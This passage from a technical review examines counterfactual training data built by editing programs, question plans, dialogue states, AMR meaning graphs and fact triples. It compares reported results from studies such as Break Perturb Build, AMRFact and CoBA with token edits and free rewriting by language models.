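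Training data doesn't always need the exact counterfactual, though. The bound from Feder and colleagues depends on how closely the generated notes match the true counterfactuals as a group, not on whether each patient's note is the one the other caregiver would have written. Matching the group is easier, and ordinary data is enough to determine what the group should look like if we also assume that the extra information from the patient's file accounts for everything that links the choice of caregiver to what the notes contain. Data alone can't confirm that assumption, so a hospital would have to judge it from what it knows about how it assigns its staff.

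## Training experiments that edit programs and question plans

Programs and question plans have an advantage over most other intermediate representations because a computer can run them, though it needs help from a reading model to run a plan. After an intervention, the pipeline can run the changed program or plan and use the result as the new label. If all the inputs are known, only one result is possible, so nobody has to guess at hidden background conditions.

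However, the label is reliable only if the parsing and regeneration are both correct. An error in either step leaves the training example with the answer to a different question.

### Break, Perturb, Build

Geva and colleagues applied their pipeline to three reading tests. DROP requires counting and arithmetic, HotpotQA requires combining facts from two paragraphs, and IIRC requires evidence from outside the main passage.

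The parser is BART, a pretrained text-to-text model, fine-tuned on 23,800 questions paired with their plans. After it writes a plan for a new question, a program searches the plan for places to apply one of six rules.

| Rule | Example | Source of the new answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add a yes/no comparison | "How many teams did the league start with?" becomes "Did it start with more than two?" | Compare the old answer with the number in the new question |
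| Change the type of the last step | "Which gallery was founded first?" becomes "How many years after the first was the second founded?" | Run the plan |
| Swap sum and difference | "How many more Hindi speakers than Kannada speakers?" becomes "How many in total?" | Find the two numbers in the passage and add them |
| Swap "both" and "neither" | "Do both plant groups include tree-like plants?" becomes "Do neither?" | If the old answer was "yes", the new one is "no" |
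| Swap highest and lowest | "Which group is smaller, people or households?" becomes "Which is larger?" | Take the other option |
| Remove a step | "How many adults, excluding seniors?" becomes "How many adults?" | Run the plan |

A second BART model, trained on the same pairs in reverse, turns the edited plan into a question. At first it did poorly on plans unlike those in its training data. DROP has no yes/no questions, for example, so the training data had no DROP plans that ended in a yes/no comparison. Geva and colleagues wrote four text patterns that converted existing questions and plans into the missing kinds, producing 4,315 extra training examples. One pattern turned "How many interceptions did Matt Hasselbeck throw?" into "If Matt Hasselbeck throw less than 23 interceptions?" The grammar is poor, but the generator can still learn from the example what such a plan means. A current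 language model would probably not need these extra examples.

The program discards examples when it is unclear how the old answer was calculated. Suppose the old answer is 30 and the passage contains the numbers 50 and 20, which differ by 30. The new answer is then their sum, 70. If a second pair of numbers also differs by 30, the program discards the example. It also discards examples whose old answer is below 10, because the original question may have required counting instead of subtraction.

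When no rule applies, the pipeline works through the plan one step at a time. A reading model looks up facts in the passage, and ordinary code does the comparisons and arithmetic. If the reading model returns a name where the next step needs a number, the pipeline discards the example. This step-by-step evaluator supplied 62% of the answers for HotpotQA but only 6% for DROP, where the rules supplied nearly all of them.

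Sometimes neither method yields an answer, but the edit still limits what the answer can be. If one group has 30 more members than another, the two together must have at least 30. Such a constraint can't serve as a training label, but it can show that an answer is wrong. Adding constraints to the DROP contrast sets lowered the consistency of one model, TASE, from 35.7% to 33.7%.

The pipeline produced 61,231 examples from the 9,536 questions in DROP's development set, and crowd workers accepted 85% of a sample. However, 92% of the examples came from the rule that adds a yes/no comparison. Only 85 examples came from changing the type of the last step, the edit that most clearly needs a plan.

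### What the models learned from edited plans

Geva and colleagues limited the training examples each rule could add to between 3% and 10% of the original training set. The table shows each model's scores before and after adding the generated examples. The first two columns of scores measure overlap with the correct answer, and consistency is the percentage of contrast sets that the model got entirely right.

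| Model and dataset | Original questions | Generated questions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASE on DROP | 83.5 → 83.7 | 54.8 → 66.5 | 35.7 → 48.9 |
| TASE on IIRC | 69.9 → 68.8 | 33.7 → 72.4 | 24.3 → 48.2 |
| READER on HotpotQA | 82.2 → 82.7 | 49.9 → 81.9 | 43.1 → 56.4 |

Consistency rose by 13, 24 and 13 points, with little change on the original questions. UnifiedQA, a model already trained on many question-answering datasets, gained only 1 to 4 points.

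The models got much better at questions from the pipeline, but their scores barely changed on the contrast set of altered questions that Gardner and colleagues' experts had written for DROP. TASE went from 60.4 to 61.1 on that set, and UnifiedQA from 30 to 29.6.

The most likely explanation is that the models learned the six kinds of edit and little else. READER's scores had originally dropped by 80 to 90 points on the yes/no questions that the rules created, so just learning to handle that format would have helped it a great deal. After training, it scored 89.1 on generated questions that crowd workers had approved, higher than its 82.7 on ordinary questions. That suggests the generated questions were easy once a model knew the pattern. The "neither" rule also adds a new spurious feature, because it labels every question "no". A model could learn to associate "neither" with "no" unless the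 step-by-step evaluator provides enough "neither" questions whose answer is "yes".

The experts who wrote the DROP contrast set were not limited to six rules, so from Joshi and He's argument about edits that cover too few features, we would expect poor transfer to the experts' questions. Geva and colleagues also chose how much data to add based on scores on the generated questions, which favours that test over any other.

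This evidence is fairly narrow. The expert-written test covered only two models, and UnifiedQA could barely do arithmetic to begin with. The larger gains on IIRC and HotpotQA had no comparable outside check. All the models date from 2021 or earlier, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a current one. Still, a large gain on a pipeline's own test questions is not enough to show that a model reasons better.

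### Editing what a customer wants

Labelling is easier in *CoCo*, the dialogue system from Li and colleagues. Its task is to record what a customer has asked for, so the edited list of requests is the label. A simple rule then updates the record of the whole conversation.

The difficulty is making the new sentence match the list. Li and colleagues trained a generator to write the customer's turn from the system's previous turn and the requests it should contain. The generator sometimes left out a request or added one. In the restaurant data, when customers gave their party size, 39% of the other details in the same turn were booking times and only 2% were cuisines. A generator trained on such data may therefore add a time that the edited list doesn't contain, which is another example of drift towards what is typical.

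Each error has its own filter. The first rejects a sentence if it lacks a required value, such as "8" for the number of people. The second uses a BERT classifier to detect which kinds of request appear in the conversation, and rejects the sentence if any is not on the list. The classifier's precision was 92.3% and its recall 93.5%, so some errors will have got through.

Three people checked the turns against their labels and found that between 96% and 99% of the edited turns matched exactly, compared with 85% of the original human turns. The original dataset contained annotation errors, and Li and colleagues had trained their generator on a cleaner version. Regeneration can therefore produce more accurate labels than those in the original data, at least when the label is a short list of facts.

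Training on the new dialogues helped all three systems that Li and colleagues tried. The best, TripPy, improved from 35.5% to 56.2% on generated dialogues with rare combinations of requests. Its score on the original test also rose, from 61.3% to 62.6%, a record in 2020. The researchers kept the training and test values separate, so the system could not succeed by memorising restaurant names.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from editing the structure, because the training data also contained token edits. When no generated sentence passed the filters, the program made a token edit by swapping values in the original sentence. The same generator produced the training dialogues and the generated test dialogues, so the original test is the more independent check. The gain on that test was 1.3 points.

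### Changing the program behind a maths problem

Programs suit mathematics because a worked solution is already close to code. In *Synthesis by Design*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate solutions into Python, with a piece of code for each step of reasoning. The solutions came from two standard datasets, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

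Their intervention adds a step to a program. Suppose the program starts with 10 daisies and uses that number to calculate the total number of flowers. The edit inserts a line that adds 4 daisies, then replaces the old quantity with the new one in every later line. Claude receives the edited program with the result of each line filled in, and writes a question and solution to match.

This partly answers Gardner and colleagues' objection that changing the correct answer requires a model that can already do the task. Claude only has to describe a calculation whose result it has seen. The new problem can in principle be harder than any Claude could solve, but more attempts failed as the programs grew longer, because Claude had trouble following them.

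Xu and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 39,000 of their examples, and compared them with models trained on equal amounts of five other datasets. On GSM8K, the new data beat the best alternative for Mistral 7B (68.3% against 60.7%) and Qwen2 7B (78.0% against 74.7%), but not for Llama 3 8B (71.3% against 72.2%). On MATH, the new data wasn't the best dataset for any of the three models. Qwen2 did best with no extra training (46.2%), and fell to 39.7% after training on the new data.

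These comparisons are weak evidence about the value of editing a program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was newer than the models that helped write the other datasets, so its explanations may have been better. Also, about a third of the 39,000 examples were original problems with a solution in code but no edit.

The GPT-4o filter rejected about 21% of the generated GSM8K problems and 42% of the MATH ones, often because someone in the story ate or worked an implausible amount, even though the arithmetic was right. Putting the rejected examples back into the training data seemed to improve results on MATH, which suggests that a plausibility check can discard useful counterfactuals.

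In *Executable Functional Abstractions*, Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) turned each problem into a program that generates variants. One of their examples asks for the smallest sum of two positive integers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and whose least common multiple is 126. The answer is 18 + 42 = 60. Changing the two given numbers to 7 and 42 produces a valid problem with the answer 35. Changing only the 126 to 40 produces a problem that has no solution, because the least common multiple has to be divisible by 6. The program therefore needs rules for choosing valid numbers as well as a method for finding the answer.

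A language model writes many candidate programs for each problem. Automatic tests discard those that crash, produce no variation, give different answers for the same numbers, or fail to reproduce the original question and answer.

These tests can miss serious errors, so the labels a program computes can be wrong even if it passes. One program that passed generates problems like (9 × 10⁸) ÷ (3 × 10³). It draws both exponents at random from 1 to 10 and drops the decimal part of the result. With the original numbers it correctly returns 300,000. But in 45% of draws the second exponent is larger, so the true answer is less than 1 and the program returns 0.

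Despite such errors, training on the variants improved accuracy. Khan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 7,500 MATH problems, with and without one variant of each. Adding the variants raised accuracy from 24.3% to 26.1% on 500 test problems, and by 2.3 to 2.5 points on two versions of FnEval, a collection of altered MATH problems. A model trained on only 2,500 originals and their 2,500 variants also scored 24.3%, matching the model trained on 7,500 originals. This small amount of evidence suggests that adding a variant helped at least as much as adding another original problem. The result is better than the one Huang and colleagues found for hand-edited inference data, although a two-point difference on 500 problems is only ten problems.

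Some evidence also suggests that seeing the original and the variant together matters. In *RE-IMAGINE*, Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) edited the programs behind GSM8K problems to test models. They had GPT-4o describe each change in words and then translate the new question back into code, and they kept the question only if the code gave the expected answer. Most models did significantly better on the altered problems when the prompt included worked examples of both originals and their variants than when it included only one kind. This is the effect one would hope for from training on counterfactual pairs, though here the pairs appeared only in the prompt.

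### Generated problems for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and receives a reward if its answer matches the label, so a wrong label rewards a wrong answer. Several projects from 2026 generate problems for this kind of training.

*Question Begets Question* (2026) uses a set of structural changes, such as inverting a problem, to create variants. It reports that a plain request to "write a similar problem" tends to produce either the same calculation in new words or a problem that tests some other skill. The method also rejects any variant with the same answer as its original. This check takes little compute and catches simple rewordings, but it doesn't establish whether the new answer is correct.

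*DéjàQ* (2026) examines the risk of letting a language model change a problem and its answer together. Models could rewrite a problem's story more easily than they could change its structure. As the model in training improved, it became harder to find problems that were both new to it and correct, though repeated changes to the same problem did not in themselves cause more errors.

Computing the answers reduces that risk, but the wording can still be wrong. *Hermes* (2026) combines problems with known answers into larger ones, for instance by chaining them, and calculates the new answers from the old. Of 1,141 such problems, 708 passed a check that they were still solvable after rewriting. The final training set included 500 of them, which made up 8.7% of the set.

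Running two programs can also measure how much they differ. *ELMER* (2026) trains a model to revise decision policies written in ordinary language. Its training examples start from an original program and an edited one, and the size of the change is measured from the programs themselves. Another language model then describes both programs in the same standard format. Using one model for both descriptions, the remedy suggested earlier for generator style, keeps its style from revealing which program is the original.

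### Programs with a hidden input

In the maths experiments, every input to the edited program is known. The pipeline sets a new value and runs the program, which covers the second and third of Pearl's steps but skips the first, abduction, which means inferring the background conditions. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) requires abduction again by hiding an input.

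One of their word problems concerns an office lunch. Each catering tray costs $68, with a 14% discount, plus an unstated service fee. Six trays cost $353.88, and the task is to find what eleven would have cost. The discounted price of six trays is $350.88, so the fees came to $3, or $0.50 per tray. Eleven trays would have cost $643.28 plus $5.50 in fees, which is $648.78. A model that omits or guesses the fee gets the wrong answer.

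Most of the problems use Python functions. Claude Sonnet 4 drafted templates with gaps for whole blocks of code, and the researchers checked them by hand. A program then filled the gaps in different ways to produce many functions.

Often more than one hidden value fits the evidence. Suppose a function multiplies x by a hidden whole number r between 1 and 5, then returns the remainder after division by 6. If x was 2 and the output was 4, r could have been 2 or 5. If x had been 3 instead, the output would have been 0 or 3, and a complete answer has to give both. The pipeline can find every valid answer by running the function with each possible r. This avoids the problem that Mouli and colleagues found with rewriters that consider only the most likely background.

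Unlike the counterfactual pairs described so far, these examples put the original case, its outcome and the change in one prompt, and the model has to infer the new outcome. This trains the model to reason about counterfactuals explicitly, rather than to learn which features matter from two separate texts.

Vashishtha and colleagues also asked each question with the hidden value revealed, to measure the effect of hiding it. GPT-4o got 93.1% of the word problems right with the value revealed and 68.6% with it hidden. On functions with three hidden values, o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, gave the complete set of answers only 42.3% of the time, although it was nearly perfect on coding questions with nothing hidden. These scores are too old to be much of a guide to the models of late 2026.

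### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Vashishtha and colleagues then trained small Qwen2.5 models in two ways, using only functions with simple if-else branches. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated a stronger model's worked solutions to 5,500 problems. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward only for giving the exact set of correct answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered completely.

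| Model | Simple branches (as in training) | Longer functions | Three hidden values | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 13.9 | 28.2 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 59.0 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, reinforcement learning | 67.8 | 58.3 | 36.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, no extra training | 20.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 | 9.0 |

Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar kinds of function at all three model sizes. Reinforcement learning, but not fine-tuning, also improved the models' scores on the word problems, even though the models were trained only on code.

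Vashishtha and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that fine-tuning generalises poorly and can even hurt. The fine-tuned 7B model improved on longer functions and on functions with three hidden values. It got worse only on loops, where its accuracy was already close to zero, and reinforcement learning didn't reach high accuracy on loops either. For the smallest model (1.5B), fine-tuning worked much better than reinforcement learning on the familiar functions (44.4% against 20.2%).

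To find out what had changed, they used o4-mini to grade the models' written reasoning. Fine-tuned models used the right strategy on familiar problems, but on harder ones they often reverted to trying every hidden value or assuming one. Models trained by reinforcement learning kept to the strategy more often, but then made arithmetic mistakes.

The experiment has no control group trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary code problems, so some of the improvement may come from general practice at tracing code rather than from the counterfactual questions.

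A related study by Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, complicates the case for reinforcement learning. They gave Qwen2.5 models full descriptions of causal models with ten variables and computed the labels with an exact solver. They trained separate models on three kinds of question: what an observation implies, what an intervention would cause, and what would have happened otherwise.

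In models with at least 7 billion parameters, reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning on the first two kinds of question, and also when the test questions were of a different kind from the training questions. But when models were both trained and tested on counterfactual questions, it did not beat fine-tuning at any size. The 3B models gained little from reinforcement learning on any kind of question, and eventually stopped working through the steps and only stated an answer.

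Lu and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability before training. Reinforcement learning strengthens good reasoning that a model already produces some of the time, so a model that almost never succeeds has little good reasoning to strengthen. The two studies are not directly comparable, because in Lu and colleagues' main experiments the fine-tuned models learned only final answers, while Vashishtha and colleagues' models learned from full worked solutions. Together, the studies suggest that training problems need to suit the model's current ability as well as have correct labels.

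### Medical guidelines as programs

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the hidden-input design to medical guidelines. A language model extracts recommendations from 841 guideline documents and turns each one into a decision tree, with conditions such as whether the patient is at least 65. After automatic checks, the trees become 2,793 Python functions. A program generates a made-up patient, runs a function to get the recommendation, changes one fact about the patient, and runs the function again. The question leaves out some of the patient's other details, so the model answering it has to infer them from the first recommendation.

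They trained Qwen3.5 9B on roughly equal numbers of ordinary and counterfactual questions, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Its average score on four outside medical tests rose from 53.3% to 58.9%. Unlike the gains from *Break, Perturb, Build*, this improvement carried over to questions the pipeline had not written. But the comparison is with a model that had no extra medical training, so part of the gain may come from the medical content alone.

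A test on guidelines left out of training gives a better comparison because it includes a model trained on direct questions and answers, without the executable functions. On cases where changing a fact should change the recommendation, the untrained model scored 49%, the directly trained model 54%, and *MedGuideX* 61%. *MedGuideX* also got both the original and the changed case right in 51% of pairs, against 41%. On the unedited cases it was only 2 points ahead.

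The pipeline had kept only the counterfactual questions in which the recommendation changed, which might have taught the model that every change to a case changes the recommendation. The results showed no sign of this. On cases where the recommendation should stay the same, *MedGuideX* scored 70% and the directly trained model 67%. With only 100 cases of each kind, chance could explain a gap of a few points. But the advantage was largest on cases where the recommendation should change, where training on counterfactuals should help most.

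## Comparisons with token edits: meaning graphs and fact triples

Turning a text into a structure and back takes more work than changing a few of its words. To find out whether the extra work is worthwhile, researchers have to train the same model once on token edits and once on structural edits. Most of the experiments with programs and plans left out the token-edit training, but a few studies of meaning graphs and fact triples include it.

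A meaning graph can't be executed to get a new answer, so in these studies the label comes from the kind of edit. For example, if an edit is meant to add a factual error to a correct summary, the new label is "incorrect". That label is right only if the edit does introduce an error and the regenerated sentence expresses it.

### Adding errors to a meaning graph

In *AMRFACT*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained a detector for factual errors in news summaries. Given an article and a summary sentence, it decides whether the article supports the sentence. Supported sentences are easy to find because CNN/DM, a standard news dataset, includes human-written summaries of its stories. Unsupported sentences are scarcer, so the researchers made their own.

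FactCC, a detector from 2020, learned from token edits such as replacing one name with another. AMRFact edits the summary's AMR graph instead, then regenerates the sentence. Take "She criticised the bank after the vote":

```
(c / criticize-01
   :ARG0 (s / she)
   :ARG1 (b / bank)
   :time (a / after
      :op1 (v / vote-01)))
```

ARG0 marks the agent, who criticises, and ARG1 marks the patient, who is criticised. One of AMRFact's edits swaps these roles, and the generator should then produce "The bank criticised her after the vote." Swapping only the words would give "The bank criticised she after the vote." The graph contains no word order or pronoun forms, so the generator chooses them for the new sentence.

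AMRFact deliberately introduces five kinds of error. The examples come from a story about the tennis player Martina Hingis, who had completed a two-year ban for testing positive for cocaine at Wimbledon in 2007.

| Error | Change to the graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Add or remove a negation, or replace a verb with its opposite | "ended" a ban becomes "began" a ban |
| Entity | Swap agent and patient, or use another name or number from the article | Hingis becomes Kournikova |
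| Circumstance | Change a time or place, or turn a permission into an obligation | 2007 becomes 2014 |
| Discourse link | Reverse the order of events, or cause and effect | "after" the test becomes "before" the test |
| Out of article | Insert something that the article does not mention | Wimbledon becomes the All England Club |

Wimbledon takes place at the All England Club, so the last change doesn't make the sentence false. It counts as an error only because the article doesn't mention the club. The printed entity, circumstance and discourse examples also contain an unintended change from "has ended" to "began", which should appear only in the predicate example.

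Some edits don't produce an error. Swapping the names in "Hingis met Kournikova", for example, doesn't change the meaning. *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) points out that a parser's graphs can closely match human ones and still be wrong about who did what to whom. If the parser has already reversed agent and patient, swapping them corrects the error, and a correct summary gets the label "unsupported".

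AMRFact's filter therefore applies two tests and keeps an altered summary only if it passes both:

entailment(original summary, altered summary) < 0.9

BARTScore(article, altered summary) > −1.8

The first score comes from a natural language inference model and is high when the altered summary still follows from the original. The second comes from a language model and measures how well the altered summary fits the article. Qiu and colleagues used it to remove summaries that strayed too far from the story. They then trained RoBERTa-large on the remaining incorrect summaries and an equal number of correct ones.

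### Graph edits and token edits, with and without the filter

The test set contained 1,117 machine-written summaries that people had checked for errors, half from CNN/DM and half from XSum, another news dataset. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported summaries, so guessing gives 50%. Qiu and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large on FactCC's data, with and without their own filter. The table gives the average score over the two halves of the test.

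| Training data | Without filter | With filter | Gain from filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token edits (FactCC) | 57.4 | 65.8 | 8.4 |
| Graph edits (AMRFact) | 61.1 | 68.2 | 7.1 |
| Gain from the graph | 3.7 | 2.4 | |

Adding the filter helped two to three times as much as editing graphs instead of tokens. Filtered token edits beat unfiltered graph edits by almost 5 points, so a team with time to build only one of the two would have gained more from the filter.

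Nearly all of the advantage of graph edits over token edits came from CNN/DM. With the filter, graph edits scored 72.3% there and token edits 67.9%, with 95% confidence intervals of ±2.5 and ±2.3 points. Without the filter, the scores were 64.4% (±3.0) and 57.6% (±3.9). On XSum the two methods scored nearly the same, with 64.1% (±1.8) and 63.8% (±2.2) with the filter and 57.8% (±2.0) and 57.2% (±1.7) without it. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap on CNN/DM with the filter is 4.4 ± 3.4 points.

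That gap is probably not due to chance, but the graph may not fully explain it. AMRFact edits sentences from CNN/DM summaries, while FactCC edits sentences from the articles themselves, so some of the gain may come from training on sentences that look more like those in the test.

AMRFact's graph edits did better than FactCC with about a sixth as much data. After filtering, AMRFact had 13,834 examples (down from 283,140) and FactCC had 81,270. However, Qiu and colleagues chose the filter's two thresholds to give the best results on the benchmark's validation data, then applied the same thresholds to FactCC. Thresholds chosen for FactCC might have narrowed the gap.

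They ran the same test on a third method, Falsesum (2022), which has a language model fill in blanks in summaries and uses no graph. Its data gave an average of 52.6% without the filter and 56.0% with it, worse than token edits. Falsesum's generator is old, so this result is only weak evidence about free rewriting by a current model.

A later detector, *FactCG* (2025), was trained on claims built from fact graphs and outperformed GPT-4o on a newer benchmark. That result compares a specialised detector with a general-purpose model, so it doesn't show whether graph-based training data works better than token edits.

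### Coherence, rare errors and the generator's style

Accuracy scores may not reflect some advantages of editing a graph. GPT-4 Turbo rated the coherence of 200 altered summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, and AMRFact's averaged 3.01 against 2.24 for FactCC's. This could matter in practice, because a detector trained on clumsy sentences may learn to reject clumsiness and so miss the mistakes of good summarisers, which are fluently written.

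A graph also lets researchers choose which errors the data contains. GPT-4 Turbo found a discourse-link error in only 5 of 1,000 Falsesum summaries. In AMRFact, such errors made up 3.7% of the total. Removing them lowered the average score from 68.2% to 63.4%, the largest drop for any error type. Removing predicate errors, which were almost ten times as common, lowered it only to 66.0%.

These numbers support the argument for covering rare errors, but the effect is surprisingly large. AMRFact's training set had only about 250 discourse-link errors, and removing them lowered the score by almost 5 points. If part of that loss is random variation between training runs, the 2.4-point difference between graph edits and token edits could be random variation too.

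Qiu and colleagues' design also has a flaw. People wrote all the supported training summaries and the AMR generator wrote all the unsupported ones, so the detector could have learned the generator's style instead of the errors. It can't have relied on style alone, because machines wrote every summary in the test, and a detector that used only style would have scored about 50%. But it may have learned less about errors than it would have without that shortcut. Regenerating the supported summaries with the same generator would remove the shortcut.

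*DEAM* (Ghazarian, Wen and colleagues, 2022), a forerunner of AMRFact, has the same flaw, but its comparison is better controlled. It trained RoBERTa-large to tell coherent conversations from incoherent ones, keeping the same coherent human conversations throughout and changing only how the incoherent ones were made. Older methods shuffled the utterances or inserted some from other conversations, whereas *DEAM* edited AMR graphs to add contradictions, wrong pronouns, irrelevant words or less engaged replies.

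The researchers compared the classifiers' scores with human ratings of coherence. On a set of 125 conversations, the correlation was 0.47 for graph edits and between 0.29 and 0.32 for the older methods. On a larger set of 2,200, it was 0.19 for graph edits and 0.14 or 0.15 for the others.

On the smaller set, much of that advantage came from the choice of errors. To make a speaker seem less engaged, the program deletes questions or the most detailed utterance. Without these edits, the correlation on the smaller set fell from 0.47 to 0.34, barely above the older methods. On the larger set, it fell only to 0.18. A program could delete questions without a graph by looking for question marks. Regeneration also tended to lose verb tenses, which gave the classifier another clue to which conversations were altered.

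### Fact triples and a vote on which words matter

*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini to extract fact triples from text. A review that praises a burger restaurant becomes triples such as (I, love, In-N-Out) and (their burger, feels, incredibly fresh).

The system, CoBA, then decides which triples to change. It uses five classifiers trained on the original data and finds the five words that most influenced each one's prediction. CoBA treats a word as important to the label if it appears on a majority of these lists, and as spurious if it appears on only one or two. In one positive review of a Nancy Drew film, for instance, BERT relied most on the name "Nancy", while two other models highlighted "enjoyed".

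CoBA uses GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the triples that contain important words so that they fit a different label, and leaves the triples with spurious words alone. It shuffles the remaining triples, drops a few and swaps gendered words. Finally, GPT-4o-mini turns the triples back into text.

The vote can fail because classifiers trained on the same data tend to learn the same correlations. If "horror" usually appears in negative reviews, most of the five classifiers may pick it. CoBA would then treat the genre as important and might change it along with the opinion, leaving the correlation in the data.

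Jin and colleagues compared CoBA with several other ways of adding data. AutoCAD (2022) uses a classifier to find the words that determine the label, blanks them out and has T5 fill the gaps to suit a new label, so it is close to an automated token edit. AugGPT (2023) asks a language model for paraphrases and keeps the original label. The human edits are the ones that Kaushik and colleagues collected, which cover only two of the datasets. These are the accuracies for BERT, where SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews:

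| Data added | SST-2 | IMDB | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 91.5 | 86.2 | 82.4 |
| Human edits | – | 93.2 | 88.0 | – |
| AutoCAD | 94.9 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| AugGPT | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 88.7 |
| CoBA | 94.9 | 95.4 | 90.1 | 91.1 |

Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models. Over all 16 combinations of model and dataset, CoBA beat AutoCAD 12 times, tied twice and lost twice. It led by 0.8 points on average.

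A test on human-edited examples is more relevant, since it checks whether a model still relies on spurious features. On edited IMDB reviews, BERT scored 87.2% with CoBA's data and 86.1% with AutoCAD's. On edited SNLI examples, the scores were 75.8% and 75.6%. Kaushik and colleagues' test split has 488 revised reviews, so the 1.1-point gap on IMDB is about five reviews. Jin and colleagues give no error bars. These gaps are too small to show that editing triples works better than editing words.

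Without added data, the scores were 52.3% on IMDB and 70.2% on SNLI, so both methods appear to help a great deal. But the IMDB score is suspiciously low. In Kaushik and colleagues' own study, BERT got 82% of the revised reviews right after training on only 1,700 original reviews.

CoBA also used a much stronger generator than AutoCAD, which could explain its lead even if the triples contributed nothing. In *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AutoCAD with free rewriting by Qwen2.5-14B, training RoBERTa-large in both cases. On the part of the MNLI test that resembles its training data, AutoCAD scored 87.4 and free rewriting 88.8 (by F1, a measure similar to accuracy). This 1.4-point lead, achieved without triples, is larger than CoBA's average lead over AutoCAD. The comparison is rough because the two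 studies used different models and amounts of data.

CoBA's results also depend heavily on its settings. With three classifiers in the vote instead of five, BERT's score on SST-2 fell from 94.9% to 91.8%, below its score with no added data. Its IMDB score fell from 95.4% to 93.1%, close to AutoCAD's 92.8%.

Another result raises doubts about whether the edits mattered. When Jin and colleagues turned the IMDB triples back into text "without any modifications", BERT scored 94.9%, only half a point below the full system. It isn't clear whether that phrase also rules out the edit that changes the label. If it does, most of the gain over 91.5% came from converting reviews to triples and back rather than from the counterfactual edit.

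### What changes besides the label

An SNLI example from Jin and colleagues shows how loosely the triples control the text. In the premise, a woman sits by the ocean, in front of blue railings, talking on a cellphone. The hypothesis, "She talks to her boyfriend about plans that night", may or may not be true, so the label is "neutral". CoBA produced a contradiction by changing the woman in the premise to a man and the hypothesis to "A man talks to his boyfriend while he is in a new car."

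The change of place creates the contradiction, since the man can't be in a car and sitting in front of the railings at once. The change of gender was deliberate but has nothing to do with the label. The edit also removes the plans for the night, for no clear reason, and adds a car. If a model learns something from this pair, nobody can tell which change was responsible. The human edit of the same example isn't minimal either, because it drops the boyfriend and changes "she" to "he", but it leaves the premise unchanged.

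Jin and colleagues don't claim to make minimal changes. They defend the looser edits by arguing that varied data helps a model generalise, and Joshi and He's findings about narrow edits give that argument some support. However, a language model can produce varied data without triples, so this isn't an argument for using triples specifically.

CoBA can also change too little. One negative IMDB review complains that a film's timeline is wrong and that a character has no motive, and concludes that the film is worth watching "but not great". The human editor reversed all of these judgements. CoBA kept both complaints and changed the conclusion to "great". Jin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the new review is close to the boundary between positive and negative. But a faulty timeline is a reason to dislike a film, and Joshi and He's argument implies that this pair teaches a classifier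 to ignore it.

Nobody knows how common either problem is in CoBA's data. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not extensively check how accurately GPT-4o-mini extracted the triples or rebuilt the text.

### Comparisons with free rewriting

No published experiment appears to have compared graph or triple edits with free rewriting by a current model while keeping the filter and the amount of data the same. A fair test would also use the same language model for both methods and score the results on human-written examples. *SynClaimEval* (2025) varies the structure by prompting a language model to write claims either directly from a summary or through a graph. But the graph-based claims are deliberately harder to check because they require combining several facts, so any difference in training value could come from the structure, the difficulty or both.

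The closest comparison is *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (July 2026). Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen studied reviews that give separate opinions on different parts of a product, such as "The battery lasts all day, but the screen is dull." A valid edit reverses the opinion of the battery and leaves the opinion of the screen unchanged. They trained a classifier on the original data and on four augmented versions of it.

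| Data added | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Score on counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| Word swaps | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| AMR edits | 86.9 | 65.3 |
| Free rewriting | 87.6 | 68.7 |
| Guided rewriting with filters | 88.4 | 74.6 |

AMR edits did about a point better than word swaps, much as in AMRFact, but free rewriting did better than both. The AMR method replaced an opinion in the graph with its opposite and regenerated the sentence. It reversed the intended opinion in 66.5% of cases, compared with 84.8% for free rewriting, and scored 47.9 for fluency, compared with 91.3. It preserved the other opinions slightly more often (67.4% compared with 64.2%), as one would expect from an explicit structure.

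The best method also uses AMR, but only to check the result. A language model rewrites the phrase that expresses the opinion, and a parser then makes graphs of the old and new sentences. Leaving out the part that was supposed to change, the program computes

links found in both graphs / links found in either graph

If the two graphs have 8 links each and share 7, the score is 7/9, or 0.78. A low score suggests that the rewrite changed something else. The method preserved the other opinions in 91.1% of cases with this check and 87.4% without it. Removing a classifier that checked the other opinions directly had a much larger effect, lowering the figure to 69.6%.

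These results favour free rewriting over AMR edits, but not conclusively. Rafiuddin and colleagues don't name the language model that did the rewriting or say whether each method supplied the same amount of data. The counterfactual test pairs also appear to come from their own system, which favours its data and perhaps any data rewritten by a language model. A better AMR parser and generator might have narrowed the gap.

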